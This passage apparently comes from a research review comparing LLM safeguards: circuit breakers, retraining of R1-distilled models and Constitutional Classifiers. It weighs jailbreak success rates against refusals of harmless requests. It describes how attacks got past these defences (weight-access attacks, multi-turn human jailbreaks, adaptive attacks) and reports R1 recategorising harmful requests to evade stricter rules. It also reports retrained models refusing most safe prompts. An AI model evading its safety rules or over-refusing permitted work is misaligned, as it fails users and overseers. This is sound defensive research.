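Before the change, Mistral 7B answered 57.8% of HarmBench requests when asked directly and an average of 79% under nine attacks. Afterwards, it answered 4.9% when asked directly and 10% under attack. The model refused far more requests, and its refusals were also much harder to break, with the approximate break rate falling from 50% to 6%. Out of 500 harmless requests from real users, it refused 17 (3.4%), up from ten (2.0%).

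A lower threshold explains very little of this. In the signal detection model, a shift that accounts for the extra refusals of harmless requests would have cut the answers under attack only from 79% to about 72%. The rest must come from discrimination, which rose from about 1.3 to 3.1.

Zou and colleagues also tested small classifiers that stopped the reply when they detected harm in the model's internal states, without changing those states. They set the classifiers to refuse about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did, so the differences in harmful answers come from the quality of the safeguard. Averaged over direct requests and four attacks, the model gave harmful answers 19.0% of the time with the simplest classifier, 14.3% with a slightly larger one and 11.2% with circuit breakers.

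Training a model on a known attack did much worse. An earlier Mistral-based model trained this way answered 7.8% of requests under that attack but 68.7% under another. It also refused 10.6% of the harmless requests.

### How the result held up

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reran one of the original attacks on the same Mistral model with better settings. Its success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2%, and to 100% when they checked 20 responses per request instead of one. The attack manipulates the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, so it requires the model's weights, which anyone can download for Mistral 7B. The same attack also succeeded every time on a version without circuit breakers, so the defence made no measurable difference against this attacker.

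In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per attempt to break a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers. Without access to the weights, the testers succeeded on 51.7% of 240 requests, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3%. The model refused 6.2% of harmless requests in the original study, which puts its discrimination at about 2.9 against the automated attacks and 1.5 against people. Zou and colleagues had designed circuit breakers for single-turn attacks, and more than nine in ten of the testers' successes across all the defences took more than one turn.

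The testers' comments also cast doubt on the finding that the circuit breakers did little harm to legitimate requests. One tester said that they ruined legitimate requests anywhere near a forbidden subject. A sample of everyday requests contains few requests of that kind, so it would miss most of this damage.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, went further and adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. Their attack success rate on HarmBench was 100% against circuit breakers. It was above 90% against most of the other defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. They object that defenders keep testing against fixed collections of old attacks, and cite a 2025 xAI document as one example.

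An estimate of discrimination applies only to the attacks used to measure it. Mistral 7B with circuit breakers had an estimated discrimination of about 3.1 against nine attacks in June 2024, but a much lower one against an attack published the next month. The original experiment still shows that a safeguard can greatly improve resistance to a given set of attacks with little change in the threshold, though not that the improvement holds against an attacker who studies the safeguard.

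### Safety retraining of R1-type models

Many researchers tried to make R1 safer because its weights were public and its safety was poor. Most worked on the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, retrained five of these, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They had noticed that R1 often identified the danger in a request while reasoning but answered anyway. They told R1 to refuse clearly harmful requests, collected 15,000 of its refusals with the reasoning attached, and trained the smaller models on them. This barely changed the smaller models' reasoning ability.

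Resistance to attack improved at every size. Under an automated attack that revises its prompts, the 7B model's harm score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.61 to 0.11, and the 32B model's from 0.73 to 0.27. The 7B model's score fell more, but the model also refused 88.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 8.4%. The 32B model refused 18.8%, up from 4.8%.

On XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, the 7B model's discrimination went from about 1.0 to 0.8, so retraining only lowered its threshold for refusing. The 1.5B model shows the same pattern. Retraining also lowered the 32B model's threshold, but it raised discrimination from 1.0 to 1.8, and the 8B and 14B models changed in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of safe prompts as slight, which is hard to accept even for the 8B model they cite. It fully answered 90.8% of the safe prompts before retraining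 and 56.8% after.

The 7B result is some of the best evidence that the threshold matters under attack. The model became no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, yet the attack worked much less often. If we treat the scores as shares of requests answered, its break rate fell from about 30% to 11%. Raising the threshold would presumably make such a model easier to break. However, a third of the training examples were refusals of jailbreak prompts, so the model may also have learned to recognise attacks.

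*STAR-1* (2025) used only about 1,000 training examples. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the resulting 7B model and another retrained version, SafePath, on harmful requests whose aim the model had to piece together from fragments. The original model gave unsafe responses about 66% of the time, STAR-1 45% and SafePath 18%. Refusals of benign XSTest prompts rose from 1.6% for the original model to 36.4% for STAR-1 and 41.2% for SafePath.

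These figures imply that discrimination fell from about 1.7 to 0.5 for STAR-1 and 1.1 for SafePath. If the original model had lowered its threshold until it refused as many benign prompts as STAR-1, it would have given unsafe responses only about 8% of the time. The estimate is rough because the harmful and benign prompts come from different tests, and the starting point is uncertain because the original 7B model refused 1.6% of benign XSTest prompts in this study but 8.4% in Zhang and colleagues'. Still, the retraining clearly did more to make the model cautious than to help it spot a hidden purpose. STAR-1 responded safely every time when it didn't have to piece together the aim.

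*SafeChain* (2025) provides another training set for the 1.5B and 7B models, but its developers tested it only on single messages in English. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compares SafeChain, STAR-1 and other methods, but its main safety figure averages three rates of harmful responses with the rate of over-refusal. A model could improve on that figure by changing its threshold, its discrimination or both, so the average doesn't show which of them changed.

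Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 as DeepSeek-R1-Safe. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the model blocked nearly 100% of 14 common kinds of harmful request but only a little over 40% of jailbreak attempts, such as role-play. Since it refused almost every plain request, its break rate must be close to 60%. The developers also trained it to avoid politically sensitive content under Chinese rules, so they may have changed the policy and the safeguards at the same time. Even so, the pattern resembles DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

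### Filters on an unchanged model

Adding a filter is a cleaner experiment because it leaves the chat model unchanged. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) wrote lists of permitted and restricted content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the chat model writes it.

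Adding classifiers for chemical weapons cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to less than 5%. The attacks included methods the researchers had kept out of the training data. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. These figures imply that the classifiers alone have a discrimination of at least 4.2.

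That is partly because most real conversations have nothing to do with chemistry and are easy to let through. Sharma and colleagues report that the added refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. When they set the thresholds, they also allowed up to five percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound alarming. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that a low refusal rate on ordinary requests can be misleading. It tested defences on a model that generates text differently from most chat models. Two defences that rely on added instructions refused fewer than 1% of science, maths and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

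In the best-known result from the 2025 work, testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak. That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so part of its strength came from a threshold too strict for any product. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.7% of traffic and blocked more of a sample of the testers' prompts than the prototype did. This looks like a large gain in the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although the testers had written those prompts to beat the prototype rather than the improved version.

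Sharma and colleagues also found that, with false alarms held fixed, the classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger, had more training data, or were trained on examples disguised in more ways. Because false alarms didn't rise, a stricter threshold can't explain those gains, so this is a very direct test of whether better engineering helps.

A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), made a similar comparison with human attackers. It replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. With so few jailbreaks, if the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would favour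 the new one at least this much about one time in four.

Results from two later versions strengthen the case. Across all three newer systems, testers found eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. The final version also refused 0.050% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the old system. Resistance apparently improved while the threshold for refusing stayed the same or rose. However, Anthropic used the systems to guard different Claude models and changed the questions and rewards between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for one of the newer versions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

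Some of the gain came from combining classifiers that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared several designs on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, again with each design set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The best design paired a separate classifier with one that uses much less compute and reads the chat model's internal state. Two separate classifiers together did less well because they tended to miss the same attacks.

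This evidence is stronger than the original evidence for circuit breakers because the attackers were people who could adapt and had money to gain. It doesn't extend to filters in general. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tried more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, though their automated attack had access to each filter's score.

### Changing what the model should refuse

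*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a method that could isolate the effect of policy. It trains a model to follow a written safety policy supplied at the time of use, so the same weights can serve customers with different rules. Its developers would let only authorised users change the policy, after a review. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a framework that adapts to a new policy without retraining.

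A researcher could give such a model a broad policy, then a narrow one, and compare the break rates on the requests that both forbid. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment with system prompts was similar, but it included no jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues came across one way a narrow policy might do harm. When they gave R1 written safety rules for several categories, it sometimes avoided the stricter rules by reasoning that a harmful request belonged in a more lenient category. A policy with a larger number of lenient categories gives a model more opportunities to do this. They mention this behavior only as a reason for choosing simpler instructions and don't measure how often it happened, so the harm is only a hypothesis, though one worth testing.

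Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate circuit-breaker model on each. Resistance improved most in the category used for training, and the improvement carried over more to similar categories than to dissimilar ones. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities helped more elsewhere than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. This suggests that a developer that leaves a subject out of its safety training would lose some resistance on neighbouring subjects and less on distant ones. Training a model to answer questions about a subject might do more damage than leaving the subject out.

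R1 1776 is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained to answer the political questions the original avoids. *R1dacted* (2025) tested it on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and the retrained model censored none of them. The test covered only political censorship, so it doesn't show whether R1 1776 also became more willing to help with weapons or fraud, or easier to jailbreak on those subjects.

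R1 would be a poor model for testing jailbreak resistance because, without its filter, it already gave unsafe responses to about 86% of questions under attack in DeepSeek's own tests. Removing its political refusals could have raised that figure by at most 14 points. The rate for direct requests had more room to rise. An effect on jailbreak resistance would be clearer in a model that starts with strong refusals, such as gpt-oss-20b.

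The same study also jailbroke the original R1 on those 10,030 prompts and got past the censorship on 97.9% of them. R1 had censored all 10,030 when asked directly, so this rate doesn't include prompts it would have answered without a jailbreak. DeepSeek had legal reasons to want these refusals to hold, so indifference is unlikely to explain why they were weak.

### The changes side by side

The table treats harm scores as shares of requests answered, and a dash means no comparable figure exists. The attack for RealSafe-R1 is the one that revises its prompts.

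| Change | Model | Success under attack | Benign requests refused | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | 79% → 10% | 2.0% → 3.4% | Mostly discrimination |
| RealSafe-R1 | R1-distilled 7B | 61% → 11% | 8.4% → 88.8% | Threshold |
| RealSafe-R1 | R1-distilled 32B | 73% → 27% | 4.8% → 18.8% | Both |
| STAR-1 | R1-distilled 7B | 66% → 45% | 1.6% → 36.4% | Threshold; discrimination probably fell |
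| SafePath | R1-distilled 7B | 66% → 18% | 1.6% → 41.2% | Threshold; discrimination probably fell |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | DeepSeek-R1 | — → just under 60% | — | Unclear |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → under 5% | Up 0.38 points | Mostly discrimination |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, final version against old system | Several Claude models | 0.019 → 0.005 serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | 0.073% → 0.050% | Discrimination |
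| R1 1776 | DeepSeek-R1 | — | Censored political prompts: 100% → 0% | Coverage |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the attacks and benign requests differ. XSTest uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while the circuit breaker and classifier studies counted refusals of everyday requests. The choice of test therefore explains part of why some safeguards appear to cause more refusals of harmless requests than others.

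Training data probably explains some of the rest. Circuit breakers and Constitutional Classifiers learned from both harmless and harmful examples, while the RealSafe-R1 models learned only from refusals. Safety training that includes no harmless requests gives a model little signal for distinguishing them from harmful ones. *ThinkSafe* reports an extreme case in which a 0.6B model trained simply to refuse rejected 83.6% of benign XSTest prompts.

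Model size also seems to matter. Trained on the same data, the larger RealSafe-R1 models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while the smaller models only refused more. Anthropic's larger classifiers also caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Researchers outside the big companies mostly work with small models, so their results may exaggerate how many harmless requests a leading model would have to refuse to resist attack.

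Most of these studies also used single messages, which are easier to defend against. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* that a safeguard that checks one message at a time will miss a harmful purpose spread over a conversation, because no single message reveals it. Anthropic's bounty programme allowed attacks over several turns, but the retraining studies reported here did not test such attacks.

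The larger gap is that researchers publish far fewer experiments that only loosen a policy than experiments that add a defence. xAI's warning about jailbreaks and Grok's reasoning mode both changed how well the model enforced its rules, and Mistral's optional prompt made a permissive model stricter. The 7B version of RealSafe-R1 shows what happens when the threshold for refusing falls, but we have to infer what would happen if it rose.

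A direct test would need four versions of one open-weight model, trained on a broad or a narrow policy, with or without an added safeguard such as circuit breakers. All four would face the same adaptive, multi-turn attacks on requests that both policies forbid. Researchers would need to score harmful answers and needless refusals separately. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which measures both, points out that a safety classifier labels the refusal of a harmless request as safe and so misses the over-refusal.
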